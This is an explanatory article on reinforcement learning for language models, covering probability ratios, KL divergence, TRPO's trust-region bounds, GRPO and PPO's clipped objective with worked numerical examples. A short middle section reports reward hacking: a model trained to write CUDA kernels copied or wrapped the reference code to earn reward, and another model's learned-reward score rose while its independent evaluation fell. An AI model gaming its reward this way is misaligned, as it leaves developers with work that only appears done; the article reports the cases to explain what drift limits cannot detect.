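# Probability ratios, PPO clipping and reference-model penalties: how they limit policy drift in reinforcement learning, and what they cannot show about the reward

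## Policies, rewards and two kinds of drift

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from scores instead of worked examples. The program tries something, a reward function scores the result, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers developed many of the methods on simulated robots and Atari games. Developers of language models later adopted them to train models to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems and write software.

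The algorithm adjusts a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. Policy drift is the change in those probabilities over training. Learning requires some drift, but an update that moves the policy too far can wreck it. Three devices limit the movement. The probability ratio divides an action's current probability by its probability when the policy took it. Clipping, the central device of proximal policy optimization (PPO), removes the incentive to push that ratio past a set bound. A reference penalty grows as the policy moves away from a frozen earlier model.

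### One cycle of training

Training runs in a loop. The policy acts for a while, and the system records each situation, the action taken and the reward that followed. The algorithm then estimates which actions did better than expected, changes the policy's parameters (the numbers inside its neural network) to make those actions more probable, and starts again with fresh data from the changed policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a version in which several copies of the policy gather data in parallel, and the optimiser then makes several passes over the pooled data in small portions called minibatches.

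*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes the usual way to apply this scheme to a language model. The situation, or state, is the prompt plus all the text generated so far, and the action is the next token, a word or fragment of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the system draws one and appends it, and the longer text becomes the next state. This continues until the model produces a token that ends the text. Normally, the reward comes only then, and every earlier token gets zero.

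The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a probability of about 0.00003. Training uses only a tiny sample of the responses the model could write.

To turn scores into a change of parameters, most of these methods start from the policy-gradient estimator:

$$\hat g = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\hat A\right]$$

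$\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that the policy gives action $a$ in state $s$, and $\hat A$ for the estimated advantage, which is how much better the action scored than the average expected in that state. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. The estimator multiplies this direction by the advantage for every recorded action and averages over the batch, so the update favours actions with positive advantages over those with negative ones. Suppose a policy chooses between two options, A and B, with probability 0.5 each. It tries A, which gets a positive advantage. A moderate step along the gradient might raise A to 0.6 and lower B to 0.4, even though the policy never tried B.

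The reward enters this formula only as a number, so the algorithm works the same way whether a computer program, a human rater or another neural network supplies it.

### Where advantages come from

Raw rewards work poorly as weights in the gradient estimate. If every response to a prompt scores between 90 and 100, the estimator pushes up the probability of all of them, and sampling noise hides the useful differences. The remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward. Han and Hu show that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged as long as the baseline does not depend on the particular response, because the effects of a constant reward cancel out on average. A well-chosen baseline therefore makes the estimate less noisy without biasing it.

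PPO usually gets its baseline from a learned value function $V(s)$, commonly a second neural network, which predicts how much reward is still to come from state $s$. The basic ingredient is the difference

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for slightly less. If the predicted reward was 0.4 before an action and 0.7 after it, with no reward yet and no discounting, the action gets credit for 0.3. PPO commonly adds up such differences over later steps, shrinking each by a further factor of $\gamma\lambda$. The setting $\lambda$ controls how far ahead the estimate relies on observed rewards before it falls back on the value function's predictions.

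*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) points out two difficulties with using a value function to train a large language model. The value function is usually about as large as the policy, and it must predict the final score from a partial chain of reasoning, which is hard because the model may later revise or contradict that reasoning.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value function. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, scores them all, and computes

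$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

When only the finished answer is scored, every token in a response gets that response's advantage. If one response in a group of four is correct and scores 1 while the others score 0, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct response an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58.

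Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rarer successes larger advantages. In a group of sixteen responses with eight successes, each success gets an advantage of 1, but a lone success among sixteen gets 3.87. If all sixteen responses score the same, none differs from the mean, so the policy learns nothing from that group.

PPO and GRPO were still the primary frameworks for this kind of training in early 2026, according to *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026). The choice between them seems to depend more on the resources they need than on what they can achieve. When DeepSeek-AI compared them on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with PPO's $\lambda$ at the common default of 0.95, but nearly as well once $\lambda$ was tuned to 1.0. This result is somewhat more credible because DeepSeek invented GRPO and had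 little reason to favor PPO.

### Three policies, two drifts

Training uses up to three versions of the policy at a time. The current policy is the one the optimiser is updating. The sampling policy generated the data now in use. The reference model is a frozen policy, usually the model from before reinforcement learning, and is used only for comparison.

The algorithm in *DeepSeekMath* updates the reference model, sampling policy and current policy in three nested loops. The outer loop copies the current policy into the reference model. The middle loop copies the current policy into the sampling policy, draws a batch of prompts and generates responses. The inner loop updates the current policy one or more times on those responses while the sampling policy and reference model stay fixed.

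DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, by reinforcement learning alone. Each update used 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 questions. To save time, the system generated 8,192 responses at once and split them into 16 minibatches, so by the sixteenth minibatch the current policy was fifteen updates ahead of the policy that had generated the data. Training ran for 10,400 updates, and DeepSeek-AI replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400. It reasoned that a policy can end up far from its starting point over thousands of updates, and it wanted to leave the policy room to explore.

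The policy can therefore drift in two ways. Its distance from the sampling policy resets to zero with each new batch, but its distance from the reference model can keep growing across batches as long as the reference model stays fixed.

Two measures of distance recur in the literature. Total variation is the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, or half the sum of the absolute differences. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two distributions' probabilities, taken under the first of them:

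$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is computed with natural logarithms. For the earlier move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), the total variation is 0.1, and the KL divergence from old to new is $0.5\log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.4)$, or about 0.020 nats.

Both measures are zero when the distributions agree, but total variation cannot exceed 1, while KL divergence has no upper limit. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to relate the two. The square of the total variation is at most half the KL divergence, so a cap on KL divergence also caps total variation. In the example, the two sides of the inequality are 0.0100 and 0.0102, so the bound is nearly tight.

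Limiting the size of each update does not limit the total drift, because small changes can accumulate. Suppose option A starts with a probability of 0.5 and each of ten updates multiplies its odds by 1.5, so that the first update raises its probability to 0.6. No single update has a KL divergence above 0.021 nats. After the tenth, A has a probability of about 0.98, and the KL divergence from the starting policy to the new one is about 1.35 nats, more than six times the sum of the ten separate divergences. Measured from new to old, it is about 0.61 nats. The two directions give nearly the same value for small moves but can differ considerably for large ones. This accumulation is one reason developers may want a reference penalty in addition to clipping.

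### How a large update does damage

Ten careful updates may take a policy to 0.98, but making the same change in one update is a problem because a batch records only what happened when the sampling policy acted, in the states it reached. It holds little or no information about states that only a very different policy would visit. Policy-gradient methods are therefore on-policy by nature, as *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it, and strictly need new samples after every update.

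An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* gives a rough idea of how much old data can hurt training. The researchers trained a small model on its own correct answers, drawn from either the initial model or the current one. The two methods worked about equally well early on, when the initial and current models were still similar. Later, training on the current model's answers worked clearly better.

The policy also gathers its own next batch of training data. A bad update in reinforcement learning can therefore make later training data worse, whereas in supervised learning the examples stay the same and the next pass over them can repair the harm. If A's good score was luck and B is really the better option, the policy needs to try B again to correct the mistake. If the update moved A's probability to 0.6, the next sixteen attempts will include about six tries of B, which is enough to start the correction.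 If it moved A's probability to 0.98, roughly three in four batches of sixteen will contain no B at all. When all sixteen tries of A in such a batch earn equal scores, GRPO computes an advantage of zero for each and the policy stays at 0.98. Similarly, if an update makes a simulated robot topple at the first step, its next batch of data will mostly show it lying on the ground.

Schulman and colleagues warn that repeated optimisation on the same data with the plain policy-gradient objective often leads to "destructively large policy updates". They also tested a probability-ratio objective with no clipping or penalty on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. This objective averaged −0.39. The average was negative because the policy for one task, a running figure called half cheetah, ended up far worse than the random policy.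 The result shows that unrestrained updates can do severe damage, but not that they do so on every task.

### The score and the aim

Clipping and reference-model penalties are meant to help a policy increase its score safely, but they cannot show whether a higher score is desirable. The intended outcome is what the designers want the policy to achieve. Training maximises a proxy reward, which the designers choose in the hope that it measures that outcome. Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward without achieving the intended outcome.

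*Kevin* (2025) describes experiments in training language models to write CUDA kernels, low-level programs that run on graphics processors, to replace reference code in the standard library PyTorch. A kernel that gave correct results earned a positive reward. In early runs, a model with 7 billion parameters often copied the reference code, wrapped it in an error-handling block, or inherited its method. The results were correct because they came from the code the model was supposed to replace, so the model earned a high proxy reward without writing a new kernel.

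The researchers trace the problem partly to the normalisation of advantages. When a model cannot yet write a working kernel, the copies are likely to be the only responses with any positive reward, so the update reinforces them disproportionately, as with the lone success among sixteen above. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, but it still took a shortcut, rewriting the easy operations and leaving those that take more compute, such as convolutions, in PyTorch. They then gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators. These remedies changed the starting model and the reward rather than tightening the limit on how far an update could move the policy.

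They could see the gap because they read the code. A training curve of the proxy reward does not show it, so *Countdown-Code* (2026), a test bed for studying reward hacking, tracks a "true reward" separately from the one used in training. The probability ratio and the KL divergence do not show it either, since both compare one set of probabilities with another. A policy can move 0.02 nats towards writing kernels or the same distance towards copying them.

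## The probability ratio and the trust region

Collecting a new batch after every update would take a lot of time and compute for a large language model. The probability ratio lets the algorithm keep using old data by giving more weight to recorded actions that have since become more likely and less weight to those that have become less likely.

### Reweighting old samples

Importance sampling is a statistical technique for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the sampling policy, $\pi$ the current policy and $r(a)$ the reward for action $a$. Multiplying each sampled reward by the probability ratio gives

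$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\,r(a)\right] &= \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\,r(a)\\
&= \sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[r(a)].
\end{aligned}$$

The old probabilities cancel, leaving the expected reward of the current policy. In the earlier move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), the ratios are 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. If the reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, the reweighted average is 0.5 × 1.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. This is the new policy's expected reward, even though all the samples came from the old one. The method works as long as the old policy gives some probability to every action that the new policy might take.

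The formula is right on average, but the estimate from a single batch can be far off. Suppose the sampling policy takes A with probability 0.98, the current policy takes each option with probability 0.5, and this time only B earns the reward of 1, so the true expected reward is 0.5. B's ratio is 0.5/0.02 = 25, so in a batch of 100 samples each appearance of B adds 0.25 to the estimate. Two appearances give the correct value of 0.5, but four give 1.0. About 13% of batches contain no B and give an estimate of zero.

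Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, roughly the number of samples divided by their average squared ratio. For the move from 0.5 to 0.6, 100 old samples are equivalent to about 96 fresh ones, but for the move from 0.98 to 0.5 they are equivalent to only about 8.

### One ratio per token or one per response

A language model's reward usually depends on the whole response, so an exact correction needs the whole response's probability ratio. This is the product of the token ratios, so small differences compound. In a 1,000-token response, the ratio is about 21,000 if every token has a ratio of 1.01, and about 0.00004 if every token has a ratio of 0.99.

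The problem remains when the token ratios average 1. Suppose the sampling policy chooses between two tokens with equal probability at every position, and the current policy gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. Each token's ratio is then 1.1 or 0.9, and the average squared ratio is 1.01. The average squared whole-response ratio is 2.7 for 100 tokens and about 21,000 for 1,000 tokens. At 1,000 tokens, it would therefore take roughly 21,000 old responses to provide as much information as one fresh response. Han and Hu warn that on long agentic tasks, in which a model takes many steps to complete a job, whole-response ratios can span several orders of magnitude, and a few responses can dominate the batch.

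Many methods therefore give each token its own ratio and add up the results. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) derives this as an approximation to the exact correction. If $w_t = 1 + x_t$ is the ratio of token $t$, then

$$\prod_t (1 + x_t) \approx 1 + \sum_t x_t,$$

which drops every product of two or more changes, such as $x_1x_2$. For ten tokens with ratios of 1.01, the exact product is 1.105 and the approximation is 1.10. For 1,000 such tokens, the exact product is about 21,000 and the approximation is 11.

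*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) bounds the difference this makes to a response's gradient. The bound is proportional to $e^D - 1$, where $D$ is the sum of the tokens' absolute log-ratios. This factor is about 0.1 when $D$ is 0.1, but about 21,000 for the 1,000 tokens with ratios of 1.01. The same change per token can therefore be harmless in a short response but make the approximation useless in a long one.

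### What the surrogate omits

The dropped products matter because an early action changes the situations in which later actions take place. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an identity that makes this precise, which they credit to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. The performance-difference identity is

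$$J(\pi) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

$J$ is a policy's expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by $\gamma$, and $A_{\text{old}}$ is the advantage of an action when the old policy makes all later choices. The expectation is over the new policy's trajectories.

The proof uses the fact that each advantage is the average of $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, where $V$ is the old policy's value function. When these terms are discounted and added along a sequence of states, every $V$ after the first cancels, leaving the total discounted reward minus $V(s_0)$. The average total discounted reward is $J(\pi)$, and the average of $V(s_0)$ is $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$.

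Grouping the sum by state gives

$$J(\pi) = J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + \sum_s \rho_\pi(s) \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A_{\text{old}}(s,a),$$

where $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the discounted number of times that the new policy visits state $s$. Old data cannot directly supply these visit counts, so the surrogate objective $L(\pi)$ uses the old policy's counts, $\rho_{\text{old}}(s)$, and leaves the rest of the formula unchanged. The algorithm can then estimate the inner sum by weighting each recorded advantage by its probability ratio. As *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) explains for language models, token ratios correct the choice of action at each recorded history, but the histories still come from the sampling policy.

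A small task shows how much this can matter. A policy chooses A or B twice and earns a reward of 1 only if it chooses A exactly once. The sampling policy chooses A with probability 0.1 each time, so its expected reward is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. In its data, A looks like a good choice at both steps because the other choice is probably B.

If the current policy raises the probability of A to 0.2 at both steps, the surrogate predicts an expected reward of 0.34, close to the true value of 0.32. If the current policy always chooses A, the surrogate predicts 1.62, which is more than the maximum possible reward, and the true value is 0. The prediction fails because 90% of the old policy's histories at the second step begin with B, while all of the current policy's histories begin with A.

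The surrogate and the true objective have the same value and gradient when the current policy equals the sampling policy. A small enough step that improves the surrogate therefore also improves the true objective, but this does not determine how small the step must be.

### A lower bound on improvement

Kakade and Langford proposed an early way to limit policy updates. Many algorithms of the time switched directly to a greedy policy, which takes whichever action has the highest estimated value. This can make performance much worse when the estimates are imperfect. Kakade and Langford instead mixed the greedy policy with the old one, so that the new policy follows the greedy policy with probability $\alpha$ and the old policy otherwise.

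Kakade and Langford's safe value of $\alpha$ depends on the policy advantage, which is the average advantage of the greedy policy's actions in the states that the old policy visits. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the policy advantage is 0.1, they guarantee an improvement of at least 0.00125 with $\alpha$ set to 0.00025, on a scale where a policy's value also lies between 0 and 1. These steps are tiny. Mixtures are also awkward for neural networks, since an algorithm would have to store and combine a growing collection of policies.

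Schulman and colleagues extended the guarantee to any pair of policies:

$$J(\pi) \ge L(\pi) - \frac{4\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action. $L(\pi)$ is the surrogate's prediction, and the term after it bounds the prediction's error. The bound includes $\varepsilon$ because the error can be larger when a single action can affect the reward more. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ grows with the length of the task because a longer task gives the policy more chances to reach unfamiliar states and more actions to take in them.

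The square on $\alpha$ comes from imagining that both policies run with the same random numbers, which lets them choose the same action in each state with probability at least $1-\alpha$. They visit the same states until their actions first differ, and the surrogate correctly accounts for that first difference. An error arises only if an earlier difference leads to a different state and the actions differ again there. The probability of both is roughly proportional to $\alpha^2$, so halving the change in the policy cuts the allowance to a quarter.

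When the two policies are identical, the allowance is zero and the right-hand side equals $J(\pi_{\text{old}})$. Any new policy that raises the right-hand side above this value must therefore have a higher expected reward than the old one. An algorithm that maximised this lower bound at every update would never make the policy worse, if it knew the advantages exactly. By Pinsker's inequality, the same argument works with $\alpha^2$ replaced by the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state.

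This certainty requires a large allowance. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the allowance is 39,600 times $\varepsilon\alpha^2$. Even a total variation of 0.01 makes the allowance about four times the largest advantage, so the bound can rule out a drop in performance only if the surrogate predicts a gain at least that large.

### Trust region policy optimization

Schulman and colleagues turned the theory into a practical algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), by relaxing it in two ways. They replaced the penalty with a fixed limit $\delta$, because the theoretical penalty made the steps very small. They also limited the average KL divergence over the states in the data, since limiting the largest would impose a separate constraint for every possible state. The resulting problem is

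$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\text{old}}}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\right]\le\delta.$$

The policies within the limit form the trust region. A smaller penalty would also have allowed larger steps. But, as Schulman and colleagues later explained in the PPO paper, it is hard to find one penalty coefficient that works across problems, or even throughout training on a single problem.

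Each update begins with a fresh batch of data and estimates of the advantages. The algorithm computes the gradient $g$ of the surrogate and uses it to make a linear approximation:

$$L(\theta)\approx L(\theta_{\text{old}}) + g^{\mathsf T}(\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

A linear approximation would not work for the KL divergence, because its slope is zero where the two policies match. The first useful approximation is quadratic:

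$$\overline{D}_{\text{KL}}\approx \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_{\text{old}})^{\mathsf T}F(\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}).$$

$F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly different changes in the parameters affect the policy's probabilities. If a policy chooses between A and B and its only parameter is the log-odds of A, then $F$ is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of A. At $p = 0.5$, a limit of 0.01 nats allows the log-odds to rise by $\sqrt{2\times0.01/0.25}$, or about 0.28, which raises $p$ to about 0.57.

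Maximising the linear function within the quadratic limit gives a step in the direction $F^{-1}g$, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the natural gradient. An ordinary gradient step treats parameter changes of equal length as equally large. The natural gradient accounts for their effect on the policy, so it moves less in directions where a small parameter change would greatly alter the probabilities.

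Computing the direction by inverting $F$ would be impractical. The network that Schulman and colleagues trained on Atari games had only 33,500 parameters, but its matrix would have had more than a billion entries. TRPO instead uses the conjugate gradient method, which approximately solves $Fx=g$ without building the matrix. The method needs only products of $F$ with vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. Ten iterations were enough in their experiments, and using a tenth of the data for these products kept the extra computation small.

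The algorithm then scales the direction $x$ by $\sqrt{2\delta/(x^{\mathsf T}Fx)}$, which gives the longest step that the quadratic approximation permits. The approximation can be poor for large changes. When A's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, for example, it gives a divergence of 0.22 nats, but the true value is 0.37.

A line search therefore checks the proposed step against the batch without using either approximation. It shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the measured KL divergence is within the limit. According to *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), the algorithm keeps the old policy if no step passes. When Schulman and colleagues left out the line search, the algorithm occasionally took steps that caused a catastrophic loss of performance.

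"Trust Region Policy Optimization" reports tests of TRPO on a pole-balancing task and on three simulated robots that had to swim, hop and walk. TRPO solved all four tasks. A natural-gradient method with a fixed step-size coefficient did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forwards. This is fairly good evidence for limiting the KL divergence directly, since the researchers picked the best of several coefficients for the natural-gradient method but used $\delta = 0.01$ for TRPO throughout. Still, the results average only five runs of each algorithm, and the largest robot policy had 8,206 parameters. On the pole-balancing task, limiting the largest KL divergence instead of the average gave similar results but somewhat slower learning.

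The limit of 0.01 did not come from the improvement bound. At the experiments' discount of 0.99, a KL divergence of 0.01 in the worst state would make the bound's allowance for error 396 times the largest advantage. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later bounded how much worse an update can make the policy when the average divergence is limited, but that bound does not ensure an improvement.

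TRPO's other drawback is computation. Conjugate gradients avoid forming the full matrix $F$, but every iteration still needs a product with it, and the line search has to evaluate the policy again. PPO replaces these steps with clipping, which needs only ordinary gradients.

### Bounds for language models

The TRPO bound breaks down for language models, because their training usually applies no discount. Setting $\gamma$ to 1 makes the allowance infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derived two bounds that use the maximum response length $T$ instead:

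$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\;\ge\; L'(\pi)-2\xi T(T-1)\,D_{\max}^2$$

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\;\ge\; L'(\pi)-4\xi\,D_{\text{sum}}$$

$L'(\pi)$ is the surrogate's predicted improvement, the average over responses from the old policy of the reward multiplied by $\sum_t (w_t-1)$. $\xi$ is the largest absolute reward. $D_{\max}$ is the largest total variation between the two policies' next-token probabilities after any possible text, and $D_{\text{sum}}$ is the expected sum, over a whole response, of the total variation at each token.

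Both bounds start from an exact formula for the surrogate's error, which multiplies the change at each token by the change in everything that follows it. The bound with $D_{\max}$ assumes that the difference between continuations can grow by $D_{\max}$ with each remaining token, which produces the factor $T(T-1)$. The bound with $D_{\text{sum}}$ uses only the fact that total variation between continuations cannot exceed 1.

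The earlier task of choosing A exactly once is short enough for the $D_{\max}$ bound to be useful. Raising the probability of A from 0.1 to 0.2 at both steps gives a predicted improvement of 0.16 and an error term of 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.1² = 0.04. The bound guarantees an improvement of at least 0.12, and the true improvement is 0.14.

The same bound is very strict at the length of real responses. With rewards no larger than 1 and 1,000 tokens, the error term is 1,998,000 times $D_{\max}^2$. Keeping it below 0.1 requires a maximum total variation of about 0.0002 per token. Raising a single token's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 would produce a total variation more than 400 times that limit.

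Whether the $D_{\text{sum}}$ bound is tighter for long responses, as Qi and colleagues describe it, depends on how the change is spread across tokens. If all 1,000 tokens change equally, keeping its error term below 0.1 requires a total variation of only 0.000025 per token, which is stricter than the $D_{\max}$ bound requires. It becomes tighter only above about 0.002 per token, where both error terms are already about 8, too large to guarantee anything. The $D_{\text{sum}}$ bound is more helpful when only a few tokens change. If only one token changes, by 0.02, its error term is 0.08, while the $D_{\max}$ term is about 800.

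*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) derives tighter bounds on the surrogate's error. For a 4,096-token response with a maximum reward of 1 and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats per token, the classical bound allows an error of 1,677. If the divergence over the whole response is also only 0.01 nats, the paper's best bound lowers this to 8.2, or 4.1 with additional information about total variation. Both values still exceed any possible improvement. Making both KL divergences ten times smaller would lower the 8.2 to about 0.8, and the bound would then guarantee an improvement only if the surrogate predicted a gain of more than 0.8.

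Practical settings far exceed these limits. Qi and colleagues' training method stops pushing a token's probability further away once its total variation passes a threshold of 0.15 or 0.2, roughly 700 to 900 times the value calculated above for 1,000 tokens. Training still remained stable in all five of their large experiments, including three that allowed responses of up to 16,384 tokens, for which the $D_{\max}$ bound would require a total variation of about 0.000014.

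The bounds are probably much too pessimistic for typical updates, since they allow for changes at every token that combine in the most harmful way. The guarantee therefore cannot explain why a threshold of 0.15 works. Developers choose such values by trying them, and a value that works for one model and response length may fail for another.

The theory is more useful as a guide to where change is risky. Changing a token can affect every token after it, so changes early in a response are riskier. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore sets stricter limits on early tokens and caps the change that accumulates along a response. Other methods, covered later, accept or reject a whole response at once.

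In all of these bounds, "improvement" means an increase in $J$, the expected value of whatever reward the designers supplied. The proofs would also hold for a reward that favoured copied kernels. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model against a learned reward model. The reward rose from 51.32 at step 150 to 70.27 at step 450, but checkpoints after step 150 did worse on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of instruction following. The researchers attributed the decline to reward hacking and reported results from the step-150 checkpoint.

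## The clipped objective, step by step

PPO builds its limit on each update into the objective itself. For one recorded action with probability ratio $w$ and estimated advantage $\hat A$, the clipped objective is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \min\big(w\hat A,\; \text{clip}(w,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big).$$

The clip function leaves $w$ unchanged if it is between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of that range. With the usual setting of $\epsilon = 0.2$, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The earlier move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) has ratios of 1.2 and 0.8, which are exactly the ends of the range.

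### The loop

Each iteration of PPO has four steps:

1. Several copies of the sampling policy act in parallel for a fixed number of steps.
2. The algorithm stores the probability of every action taken and estimates its advantage. Both numbers then stay frozen.
3. The optimiser splits the batch into minibatches and works through all of them several times. Each full pass is an epoch. For each minibatch it computes the current probabilities, divides them by the stored ones and takes a gradient step on the average clipped objective.
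4. The current policy becomes the new sampling policy, and the algorithm discards the old data.

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) uses a common configuration for simulated robots. It collects a batch of 2,048 environment steps, splits it into 32 minibatches of 64 and trains on them for 10 epochs. That makes 320 gradient steps per batch, or about 156,000 in a run of one million environment steps.

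At the first gradient step after sampling, every ratio is 1, so the clipped objective has the same gradient as the ordinary policy-gradient estimator. Clipping can have an effect only from the second step, so an implementation that takes one gradient step per batch never clips anything, as long as the stored probabilities are accurate.

If the policy and the value function share a network, the full objective also includes the value function's squared prediction error. It may include an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more actions.

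### Four cases

The effect of clipping depends on the sign of the advantage and on which way the ratio has moved. With $\epsilon = 0.2$:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Objective | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | none |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | none |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | lowers the probability |

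If a good action is already 30% more likely than when the policy took it, its objective stays at 1.2 however much further the ratio rises, so the sample adds nothing to the gradient. A bad action that is already 30% less likely also adds nothing. If a good action has become less likely or a bad action more likely, the policy has moved the wrong way, and the sample still contributes a gradient to correct it. Such changes are common because one network produces all the probabilities, so a step that makes one action more likely can easily make a good action in a similar situation less likely.

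The minimum preserves these corrections. Without it, the objective for the good action at 0.7 would be the clipped term, 0.8, which does not change with the ratio. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) points out that such a sample would lose its gradient even though its objective is worse than at the start.

In *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, Jin, Li and Wang (2024) proved that, with suitably shrinking step sizes, PPO approaches a point where the gradient of the expected reward is zero, apart from estimation bias. But their derivation keeps the gradient only for samples inside the range, so strictly speaking it covers the version without the corrections.

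Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, gives a simpler formula that is exactly equivalent:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \min\big(w\hat A,\; \hat A + \epsilon|\hat A|\big).$$

The second term caps the objective at 1.2 for an advantage of +1 and at −0.8 for an advantage of −1. *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2023) relates the objective to the hinge loss, a standard loss for training classifiers. Under a hinge loss, an example contributes to the gradient until the classifier gets it right by a set margin. Similarly, an action in PPO contributes until its ratio has moved by $\epsilon$ in the right direction.

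The unclipped gradients can also keep a ratio inside the range when advantages are noisy. Suppose an action gets an advantage of +1 in half of its samples and −0.5 in the other half. Up to a ratio of 1.2, the positive samples outweigh the negative ones and the average objective rises. Beyond 1.2, the positive samples no longer contribute a gradient, but the negative samples still pull the ratio down, so the objective peaks at 1.2. Liu proves that if an action's advantage takes both signs and its ratio can be chosen independently of the others, the best ratio lies within the range. If all the samples have positive advantages, the objective is flat beyond 1.2, so it doesn't pull the ratio back.

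Clipping also makes the baseline more important, because the sign of the advantage matters so much. Adding a constant to every advantage leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged, but Liu shows that it can change which policy maximises the clipped objective.

### What "pessimistic" means

Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic bound because it never exceeds the unclipped surrogate. It leaves out changes in the probability ratio beyond the clipping range when they would improve the surrogate, but counts them in full when they would make it worse.

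In the earlier task of choosing A exactly once in two tries, the sampling policy chooses A with probability 0.1 each time and has an expected reward of 0.18. For a policy that always chooses A, the unclipped surrogate predicted 1.62. With exact advantages and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipped version predicts about 0.15, which is below 0.18, so the change no longer looks worthwhile. The whole reduction comes from the cap, which cuts the predicted gain from choosing A on the first try from 0.72 to about 0.03, and the predicted gain from choosing A after B from 0.81 to about 0.03. The predicted loss from choosing A after A stays at 0.09 because the clipped objective counts changes for the worse in full, and this loss now outweighs the gains.

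The true expected reward of always choosing A is 0, which is lower still. Unlike TRPO's theoretical objective, the clipped objective is a lower bound only on the surrogate, not on the expected reward.

Schulman and colleagues also measured the clipped objective along the direction of PPO's first update on a simulated hopping robot. It peaked at a KL divergence of about 0.02 nats from the starting policy and fell beyond that point, while the unclipped surrogate did not penalize large updates in this way. Changing the probabilities of two actions from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4) produces the same divergence.

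### The missing floor and dual clipping

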